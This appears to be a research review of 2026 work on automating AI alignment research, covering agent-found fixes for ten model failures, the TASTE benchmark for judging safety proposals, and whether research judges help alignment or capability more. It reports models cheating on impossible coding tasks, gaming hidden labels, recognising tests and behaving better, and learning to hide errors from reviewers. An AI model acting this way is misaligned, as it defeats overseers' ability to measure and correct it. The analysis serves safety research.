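The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If one benchmark doesn't improve, the geometric mean is zero, so a method can't score well by exploiting a single benchmark.

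| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something false under pressure, against its own belief | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
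| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

Chen and colleagues then tested the methods in three other ways. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also nearly always improved behaviour in Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI invents a scenario to elicit misbehaviour from the model and another scores the conversation. Petri is the cleanest test of the three, because Chen and colleagues used the unseen benchmark to choose which method to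 audit.

Using several benchmarks was essential. When agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, their winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2% on a second and made the model worse on a third (−12%).

The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, who proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

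This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't test an idea and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. On deception, Anthropic reports that human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average and the agents' winning methods closed 85%. But that compares an average idea with the winner of a long search, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The study is strong evidence that agents can search for fixes quickly and cheaply once someone has supplied good benchmarks, but much weaker evidence that they have better ideas than human researchers.

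### What the deception score leaves out

The deception benchmarks come from MASK, which compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. For example, a small model may correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital, then give a different answer when a user offers a $200 tip for one they would like better. The agents' best method used pairs of passages that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, and trained the model to correct the false statements and accept the true ones.

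This is an improvement, but it covers only one kind of deception. Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate problems, and note that a fix for one may not fix the other. They chose unseen benchmarks to test the same kind of failure in new settings, so when they report that a method generalises, they mean only to new examples of that kind of failure.

MASK also relies on the model's neutral answers to establish what it believes, so a model that told the same lie in both settings would look honest. This is a minor problem for a model with 2 billion parameters, which has little reason to plan consistent lies, but people would worry about it in a much more capable system.

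The Petri results, scored from 1 (safest) to 10, suggest that even lying under pressure is less thoroughly fixed than the benchmark score implies.

| Model, in three-turn audits | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the agents' leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The winning method for prompt injection closed 86% of the gap between the untrained model's audit score and the best possible score, close to its 79% on the benchmarks. The winning method for deception closed only 28% of that gap, despite its 82% on the benchmarks, and did no better in audits than a method from the middle of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, so they can't say why the gains levelled off. But a developer who used the benchmark score as a reward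 could keep raising it long after the model had stopped becoming more honest.

The check for side effects was also fairly lenient. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so it ruled out a collapse in ability but not a moderate loss.

In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, using about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. Carlsmith's plan likewise needs one AI to help align a more capable one. But here Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent test. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the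 gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Judging safety proposals

TASTE, a test that Baig and colleagues released in August 2026, measures whether a model prefers the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. It uses researchers' preferences as the standard because nobody can score a research proposal by running a benchmark on it.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. It first read 93 project proposals by human researchers and inferred what questions might have prompted them. After some filtering and some additions by hand, there were 45 questions, and Opus 4.6 wrote three new proposals for each. One question was how to anticipate attacks by an AI that has studied the weaknesses of the system monitoring it, and one of the proposals for it was to measure whether such an AI attacks more successfully after seeing records of its own earlier sessions.

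Ten researchers with between six months and four years of safety experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers per question. At first, when one researcher preferred a proposal, another shared that preference only 53% of the time. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Among the revised judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about, agreement with people outside the discussion rose to 68%. Averaging the two partners' original scores didn't improve agreement, so the discussions did more than cancel out noise. For example, 17% of the disagreements arose mainly because someone had misread the proposal.

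Baig and colleagues then filtered the judgements to get pairs with a clear winner. They kept a pair if one researcher had strong confidence in both scores and the scores were at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal had appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs that passed the first two filters. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. A single researcher's preferences determined the correct answer for 38 of those pairs.

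They estimate that other researchers would choose the correct answer 77% of the time. Most pairs combine proposals written for different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. The estimate therefore compares one score for each proposal, often from two different people. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The estimate also depends on which pairs the ten-pair limit removes, and other choices give estimates from 70% to 82%.

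Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models tested, choosing the correct answer in 60% of the 92 pairs. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so this result is only just distinguishable from guessing. Even that overstates the evidence, because the best of 19 models guessing independently would also score about 60% on average. The actual scores average 52% and vary about as much as they would if every model were guessing. However, Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned for as long as it could, which is some evidence that it wasn't just lucky.

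For reinforcement learning, the most important pairs are proposals written for the same question, because GRPO compares attempts at the same task. Fable 5 got only 31% of these pairs right when it could see the question, compared with 69% of pairs from different questions. With only 18 same-question pairs, this doesn't show that it was worse than guessing. A plausible cause of the low score is that the models often chose the proposal that answered the question more directly, even though they were instructed to judge the quality of the idea. Hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by an average of 17 percentage points across five models, and Fable 5's accuracy rose to 47%.

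The models also seem to weigh the wrong qualities. Baig and colleagues had five models rate which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more important. The novelty ratings correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but barely with the models' own preferences. The models' preferences closely followed their importance ratings, which barely correlated with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). A judge might therefore agree with experts more often if it gave novelty more weight.

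### Why 60% can't be compared with 83%

The judge trained on citations scored 82.7% on its own test, but that test differs from the one on safety research in almost every respect. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that safety research is much harder to judge.

The citation judge had trained on hundreds of thousands of similar pairs, while the models on TASTE had no such training. The citation test used real papers with very different numbers of citations. The TASTE proposals all came from one model, which had already discarded its weaker ideas and polished the rest into the same format. Random guessing scores 25% on the citation test but 50% on TASTE, which averages a model's answers over both orders of each pair.

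The highest achievable scores also differ. Citation counts are recorded facts, so a perfect predictor of citations would score 100%. TASTE's answers are individual researchers' opinions. If every researcher matched the experts' shared view equally often and independently, 77% agreement between them would mean that each matched it about 87% of the time. A judge that always gave the shared view would therefore score about 87%.

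TASTE shows that current models predict these researchers' preferences poorly, but not how much harder safety proposals are to judge than other research. Measuring that difference fairly would require testing the same judge on citation pairs and safety proposals, with equally large differences in quality and the same scoring.

Other tests of conceptual work also rely on experts' opinions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks of reasoning about topics where experiments offer little practical help, such as philosophy and the future of AI. Its main dataset consists of arguments that experts have rated.

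### When the experts are wrong

A judge that matches experts is useful only if the experts are usually right. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that they may not be on some of the most important questions in alignment. The argument is about honest mistakes that nobody catches, and it doesn't assume that AI researchers would sabotage the work.

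Suppose a company uses its current AI to help decide whether the next one is safe. It wants to know the probability that the next AI is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Because the company can't measure this by giving the AI a real chance to cause serious harm, it has to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much it can infer from the results about the next AI.

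Bowkis and colleagues consider alignment research a hard-to-supervise task, meaning one on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Such flaws can last a long time even in successful sciences. For example, most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, though they had no good evidence for it.

**Correlated evidence.** The company also has to combine its results, and it can get this wrong even if every study is sound. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI is scheming. It runs ten studies, each of which detects scheming half the time and never raises a false alarm, and all ten find nothing. If the studies are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose they all rest on one assumption about how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong, in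 which case none of the studies could have detected anything. The probability then falls only to about 9%, and ninety more studies based on the same assumption would leave it at about 9%.

AI could make this problem worse. Copies of one model may share blind spots that different human teams wouldn't, and people would have trouble tracing all the connections between the thousands of studies those copies produce.

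Suppose an AI's research contains 100 errors and reviewers catch 90. If training penalises the AI for every error they catch, it may learn to avoid those 90 and keep making the other 10. The research has improved, but reviewers now find nothing wrong with it and may conclude that it is flawless. If some of the remaining errors make results look more convincing, training will make those errors more common.

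An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that puts a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can learn the test's purpose from the filename. Later AI systems may produce arguments that people can't follow at all.

Physicists eventually gave up the aether because experiments contradicted it, and being wrong in the meantime did little harm. But if a company wrongly concludes that a powerful AI is safe and releases it, the damage may be done before anyone discovers the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AI researchers have to perform these hard-to-supervise tasks reliably the first time.

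The least certain claim is that errors in AI research will be harder to find than errors in human research. Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons to expect this but no measurements. They cite current examples, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, but acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The problems of correlated evidence and the lack of safe feedback don't depend on this claim. They also affect human researchers, so leaving AI out of the work wouldn't solve them.

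### Why a judge trained on approval inherits the problem

A judge trained to predict experts' approval also learns any error the experts share. If most safety researchers overrate a certain kind of honesty test, for example, the judge will reward proposals that use it.

The filtering behind TASTE can't remove errors that all the researchers share. Discussion helps when one researcher has misread a proposal or doesn't know about earlier work, since the other can point it out. Keeping only confident, clear-cut preferences makes the answers more consistent. But if all ten researchers hold the same false belief about which techniques will work on future AI systems, preferences based on it will pass both steps.

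Omissions are also difficult to assess. An expert can usually check a judge's claim that a safety argument overlooks a possible failure, but has nothing specific to check when the judge finds no omissions. Rewarding a judge for valid criticisms might therefore train it to find many flaws, but it wouldn't show how many remain.

So a judge trained on approval could be good at rejecting weak proposals, such as those that repeat published work, but still be unsafe to trust with a final verdict that an AI is safe.

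The ten-failures study avoids part of this problem because it tested fixes on benchmarks instead of relying on reviewers' opinions. But people still chose the benchmarks, and one of the judgements that Bowkis and colleagues worry about is how strongly a better deception score indicates that an AI is honest.

### Can generalisation or oversight solve it?

One reply is that a model could learn good judgement from tasks that people can check and then apply it to those they can't. For example, a developer could train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would learn what makes models dishonest and could then design better tests. Bowkis and colleagues object that if the existing tests miss some kind of dishonesty, the model may learn nothing about it. The developer also can't measure how well the skill transfers without a way to grade the harder task.

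They are also unconvinced by the fact that models trained mostly on checkable tasks have become good at writing, because people can easily tell good writing from bad, so developers could train models on that directly. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models at long practical tasks, but they scored 51% and 48% on TASTE. The margin of error is 10 points, so this is only weak evidence that the skill doesn't transfer by itself.

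The other main reply is scalable oversight, a set of methods that let people or weaker models supervise work they couldn't judge unaided. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue over whether a claim is true until they reach one narrow point that decides it, and a person judges only that point.

This works best when a claim breaks into steps that people can check. In alignment, some of the steps will be difficult judgements, such as how well the results of an experiment on a deliberately deceptive small model apply to a large one. The method still helps if the steps are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true. Existing methods also have no good way to combine many uncertain answers that may all be wrong for the same reason. In the example with ten studies, a person could judge every study correctly and still end up with 0.1% instead of 9%.

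Carlsmith agrees that these methods may have limits, and doubts that a large team of untrained people could evaluate new work in string theory, even with AI systems debating it for them. But he thinks experiments can reduce much of the uncertainty, and automated researchers could run a great many of them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of experiment. One is to give non-experts a question that experts can answer reliably, and see which methods bring them closest to the experts' answer. The other is to use research projects that finished after a model's training data ends, so the experimenters know the outcome but the model hasn't seen it.

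The second approach is better suited to finding errors that experts share, because it can check the judge's answers against what happened instead of anyone's opinion. A judge could read the evidence available before a surprising result and estimate how likely that result was. If it did this well in cases where most experts had been wrong, that would be the best available reason to trust it beyond their judgement. Alignment is a young field with few such cases, and none involves an AI more capable than the people studying it.

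## Do better judges speed up capability research more than alignment research?

Alignment methods have to be ready before the systems that need them, so a judge that speeds up both alignment and capability research could make people safer or less safe, depending on which it speeds up more. A judge could be worse at scoring alignment research than capability research and still speed up alignment research more, because its benefit depends on how much each field could already measure without it.

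### Lermen's asymmetry argument

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) argues that automation favours capability research, partly because capability research has better metrics. When SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, came out in 2024, the strongest publicly reported model solved about 20% of it. By early 2026, several models had passed 85%. Properties like honesty and corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) are much harder to define and score. Lermen accepts that some parts of alignment have benchmarks, and mentions one for methods of studying models' internals. The ten failures that Chen and colleagues worked on are a larger exception than that benchmark.

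Another problem with alignment tests is that a model may notice the test and behave better. Lermen cites Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model mentioned being tested about 1% of the time, but probes of its internal activity detected awareness of testing in 29% of transcripts. When researchers suppressed that internal signal, misbehaviour rose modestly. A judge that rewards alignment methods for good test results may therefore favour methods that teach models to recognise tests.

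Lermen contrasts this with capability research, claiming that a model can't fake high performance there. That is too strong, since agents in the weak-to-strong study raised their scores by working out hidden labels. But customers soon find out if a company releases a model with an inflated coding score, whereas the company may not find out that a model behaves well only during tests until the model does something harmful.

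Alignment also has conceptual questions that capability researchers can mostly ignore, such as what an AI should do when the people it answers to give conflicting instructions.

The asymmetry could also weaken oversight of the automated researchers. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents would write about a trillion tokens a day, while 1,000 full-time researchers could read about 100 million words. People would see roughly one part in 10,000. An automated overseer would have to summarise the rest, and making that overseer trustworthy is itself an alignment problem.

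This is good evidence that capability research is easier to automate in general than alignment research. But a better judge wouldn't necessarily widen the gap, because developers can already train models on measured results without one.

A stronger reason to expect judges to favour capability research is their training data. Falck and colleagues trained Faraday entirely on machine learning papers. Lin and colleagues built a predictor that learned which changes lower a language model's loss, which is purely capability research. Some of what such judges teach, like running the right comparison, is just as useful in a safety experiment. But a judge that learned what good research looks like from benchmark improvements will probably be better at recognising further improvements than at recognising a new way for a safety test to fail.

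### Why alignment research might gain more

The same difference in metrics can also support the opposite conclusion, that better judges speed up alignment research more. A judge adds little for a team speeding up a training script, which needs only a timer, while a team trying to decide whether an honesty test measures honesty has no comparable measure.

Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that alignment research is held back mainly by strategic judgement and formalisation, which means turning a vague worry into a precise question. For example, researchers would have to define "deceptive alignment" well enough to be confident that a test for it tests the right thing. Africa reports that three of the team's five research agendas explicitly lacked such questions. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to roughly double the speed of this work by serving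 as a brainstorming partner, and expected no larger change within 18 months.

Africa thinks a new way to check claims about alignment could change that. One example is a tool that quickly turns a formal definition into predictions that experiments can test. This would move some conceptual work into the kind of science people are good at evaluating.

But such a tool would be much better than the judges developers have now. The models tested on TASTE barely predicted which safety proposals experts prefer, and matching experts wouldn't be enough if, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, experts make some of the same errors. So alignment research has more to gain from a good judge but needs one that is harder to build.

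Compute also affects the comparison. Chen and colleagues' agents needed only short training runs on one GPU, while a single full-scale pre-training run can take thousands of GPU-hours. Where experiments use that much compute, extra research labour adds less. Under the square-root model, in which labour and compute matter equally, doubling the useful labour speeds up capability research by 41%. If labour matters more in alignment research, with an exponent of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the same doubling speeds it up by 74%. The exponents are guesses, and some safety research needs large models too. A judge that predicts experimental results could instead favour capability research, because it saves compute and capability research uses more of it.

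Capability research may also lose some of its advantage in measurement. Once models can do projects that take a month, testing them properly takes much longer than asking them a set of short questions. Developers will then want judges that can predict from partial work whether a new model is better.

### How much a judge adds

Suppose AI speeds up a share $f$ of a field's work by a factor of $s$, and people do the rest at their usual pace. The whole field then goes faster by a factor of

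$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $s = 10$ and AI already covers 80% of capability research and 40% of alignment research. A judge raises those shares by letting AI take over work that people had to assess themselves. Nobody has measured the real values.

| Field | Share AI covers, before and after the judge | Speed compared with no AI, before and after | Gain from the judge |
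|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research, first case | 0.80 to 0.90 | 3.6 to 5.3 times | 47% |
| Alignment research, first case | 0.40 to 0.60 | 1.6 to 2.2 times | 39% |
| Capability research, second case | 0.80 to 0.85 | 3.6 to 4.3 times | 19% |
| Alignment research, second case | 0.40 to 0.70 | 1.6 to 2.7 times | 73% |

In the first case, the judge covers an additional 20% of alignment research and an additional 10% of capability research, yet capability research gains more. In a field that is already largely automated, people's remaining work takes up most of the time, so removing half of that work has a large effect. To match capability research's 47% gain, the judge would have to raise the automated share of alignment research from 40% to about 63%.

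In the first case, the judge takes over half of people's remaining work in capability research and a third in alignment research. In the second, it takes over a quarter in capability research and half in alignment research. If it took over half in both fields, capability research would gain 47% and alignment research 73%. Under these assumptions, an equally useful judge would therefore help alignment research more, and capability research gains more only if the judge takes over a sufficiently larger fraction of its remaining work.

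The answer therefore depends on which new tasks the judge can assess. A judge that predicts whether a change to a training recipe will work at full scale mostly helps capability research, while one that predicts whether a safety test's result will hold for a larger model mostly helps alignment research. A judge that checks whether code matches a paper's claims helps both.

The formula also assumes that the judged work is good enough to use. If people have to check the newly automated alignment work in the second case, and checking takes a quarter as long as doing the work themselves, the gain falls from 73% to 44%. If they skip the checks, the gain stays at 73%, but the field may build on wrong results. Capability researchers can take that risk more often, because a failed training run usually exposes the mistake.

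### Judges as a form of oversight

Developers may have trouble building judges that help only capability research or only alignment research, because teaching a model to judge work that people can't easily score is close to the central problem of scalable oversight.

Falck and colleagues make this connection themselves. Faraday directs a coding agent that may be nearly 200 times its size, and they describe this as successful oversight of a more powerful model. They add that people can read Faraday's reasoning, while the larger model's is hidden behind its developer's interface.

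This is useful evidence that a small model can learn to manage a large one, but it doesn't test the hardest part of scalable oversight. Faraday's rewards came from GPT-5.5, so a strong model supplied much of the supervision. The coding agent also had no apparent reason to deceive Faraday. Falck and colleagues say in their announcement that they are still investigating scalable oversight and reward hacking.

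A general solution to the weak-to-strong problem would also help both alignment and capability research. It would let people with unreliable judgement train a much better judge, and companies could use it to train judges of safety arguments or of ideas for training more capable models.

The two fields would not necessarily gain equally, though. If a general method took over half of people's remaining work in each, the figures above imply that alignment research would speed up by a further 73% and capability research by 47%. That would narrow the relative gap between them, but capability research would still have sped up more overall, to 5.3 times its original speed compared with 2.7 times for alignment research.

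Researchers who want to help alignment more than capabilities can choose problems where the two overlap less. They could train a judge to find flaws planted in safety arguments, or to recognise when ten studies all depend on one assumption. These judges could help capability researchers too, but less directly than a judge trained to predict which experiment will lower the loss.

### If companies build judges anyway

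Companies have strong commercial reasons to automate research, whatever safety researchers do. Lermen reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Falck and colleagues' company needs judges to train its AI scientists.

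If companies will build general research judges soon anyway, a safety researcher who builds one only makes it arrive earlier. A less powerful judge can therefore do much more good if nobody else was about to build it. Suppose a researcher brings a general judge forward by three months, and it speeds up capability research by 47% and alignment research by 73%. Capability research then gains about six weeks of progress and alignment research about nine weeks, measured at each field's pace before the judge. If another researcher builds a judge for safety work that nobody else would have built for two years, and it speeds up alignment research by only 39%, that adds about nine months of alignment progress.

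Safety researchers can also rely too heavily on the argument that someone else would develop the same method anyway. Few groups have published complete methods for training models on judged research, so each newly published method may save competitors months of work. A researcher who thinks companies would have found a method sooner than they actually would have will underestimate the harm of publishing it.

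Companies will also build some of the judges that alignment research needs, because reward hacking makes their products worse and an automated researcher that invents results wastes their compute. Companies have less commercial reason to study errors that never reach customers, such as overconfidence in a safety argument that doesn't lead to an accident for years.

Public data for judging safety research is also scarce. TASTE is much smaller than the dataset behind the citation judge. Safety researchers could help by collecting more cases, which would be useful for testing judges even if companies did all the training.

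### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops that determine whether safety work keeps up with capabilities. In the capability loop, AI systems help build more capable AI systems. In the safety loop, they help keep people safe through work such as alignment research, risk assessment, and coordination between companies or countries. At every stage, the safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or restrain it.

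A simple model shows what a judge does to this race. Lermen supposes that an automated researcher's capability $C$ grows in proportion to itself, at a rate $k$. Let alignment progress $A$ come partly from AI, in proportion to $C$, and partly from people, who contribute a steady amount $h$:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = kC \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = aC + h$$

Here $a$ is how productive AI is at alignment research. Dividing the second equation by the first gives the alignment progress made per unit of capability progress:

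$$\frac{dA}{dC} = \frac{a}{k} + \frac{h}{kC}$$

In the second case in the table, the judge speeds up alignment research by 73% and capability research by 19%. If $a$ and $k$ rise by those amounts, the first term rises by 45%. In the first case, the term falls by about 6%. If both fields speed up equally, it doesn't change.

The second term always falls when $k$ rises, because people have less time before the next advance. If capability research speeds up by 47%, each doubling of capability takes 32% less time, so people complete 32% less work per doubling. Alignment research by AI therefore has to speed up by more than capability research to make up for this. The model leaves out bottlenecks such as slow experiments, which Lermen acknowledges could prevent explosive growth.

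Society's other responses to AI could also come too late. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that people already take years to understand a new technology's effects and respond to them. A law that takes three years to pass could arrive in time for a system that is four years away, but not for one that is two years away.

It also matters which field gets a judge first. Suppose that, at the current pace, an AI that needs a certain safety method is four years away and the method is five years away. If a judge doubles the speed of both fields, the AI arrives in two years and the method in two and a half, which is still too late. But if alignment researchers get the judge a year before capability researchers, both the AI and the method take two and a half years, so the method is ready just in time. Without the head start, the judge would have to make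 alignment research 2.5 times as fast for the method to be ready when the AI arrives.

A company could give alignment research a head start by letting its safety teams use a new judge first. That lead would be hard to keep, because safety and capability teams often share tools and the company's leaders would know that the judge works. Waiting to use the judge for capability research could also put the company behind competitors that don't wait.

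Large jumps in capability between models would make a lead harder to use. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues analyse, each generation of AI helps to align the next. The hope is that the difference in capability is small enough for each generation to manage the necessary research. If a judge produced larger jumps in capability without improving alignment research as much, each generation would find it harder to align the next.

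### What would settle the question

Nobody has good data on whether AI helps safety teams more than other teams, let alone on the effect of judges. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how AI is automating AI research. To compare safety with capability research, they recommend that companies test AI on tasks from both and survey staff in different teams. They also recommend trials comparing people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI, though these take more effort.

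Tests on research tasks are the easiest of these to repeat, but they include only tasks that somebody knows how to score. AI could improve quickly on the measurable part of alignment research while making little progress on the rest, and the tests would then make the field look more automated than it is.

Surveys can cover the rest, though people find it hard to estimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median worker reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, but by the median estimates, their work had become only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. One reason for the difference is that AI makes some unimportant tasks so easy that people start doing them. A researcher might quickly build an interactive display of data that wouldn't have been worth the time before. Similarly, a safety team could run many more experiments without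 learning much more about whether a model is safe.

Even estimates of value may be too high. In an earlier METR study, people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent by 40 percentage points on average. METR recommends carefully defining what the survey measures and also asking managers or productivity researchers. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and wording.

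Some of this error could cancel out in a comparison between teams. If safety and capability researchers both overstate their gains by 30%, the ratio of their gains is still right. But capability researchers get clearer feedback, so they may correct their estimates sooner. The comparison would then overstate alignment research's gains relative to those of capability research.

The figures companies already track don't separate alignment research from capability research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, which is a measure of capability. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra describes, also depends on whether AI has doubled overall capability progress. A company could cross that threshold whether its alignment research was moving three times as fast or hadn't sped up at all.

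Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how companies allocate compute. The compute figures could reveal whether a company devotes its new research capacity to safety, but not how much useful research that capacity produces.

A direct test would give all teams the same AI agents and compute, and give randomly chosen teams in each field access to the same judge. Outsiders would then assess the results using measurements the teams hadn't seen. For alignment projects, they could check whether a finding still held for a larger model released later. The trial would need many teams, and it couldn't assess safety claims that nobody can test yet.

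Time records could be an easier way to estimate $f$, the share of work that AI covers. Chan and colleagues suggest software that logs how researchers divide their time between activities. If companies reported this separately for safety and capability teams, before and after introducing a judge, outsiders could see which tasks people had stopped doing themselves. They would also need to know how many mistakes the judge let through, since researchers might have stopped checking work that still needed it.
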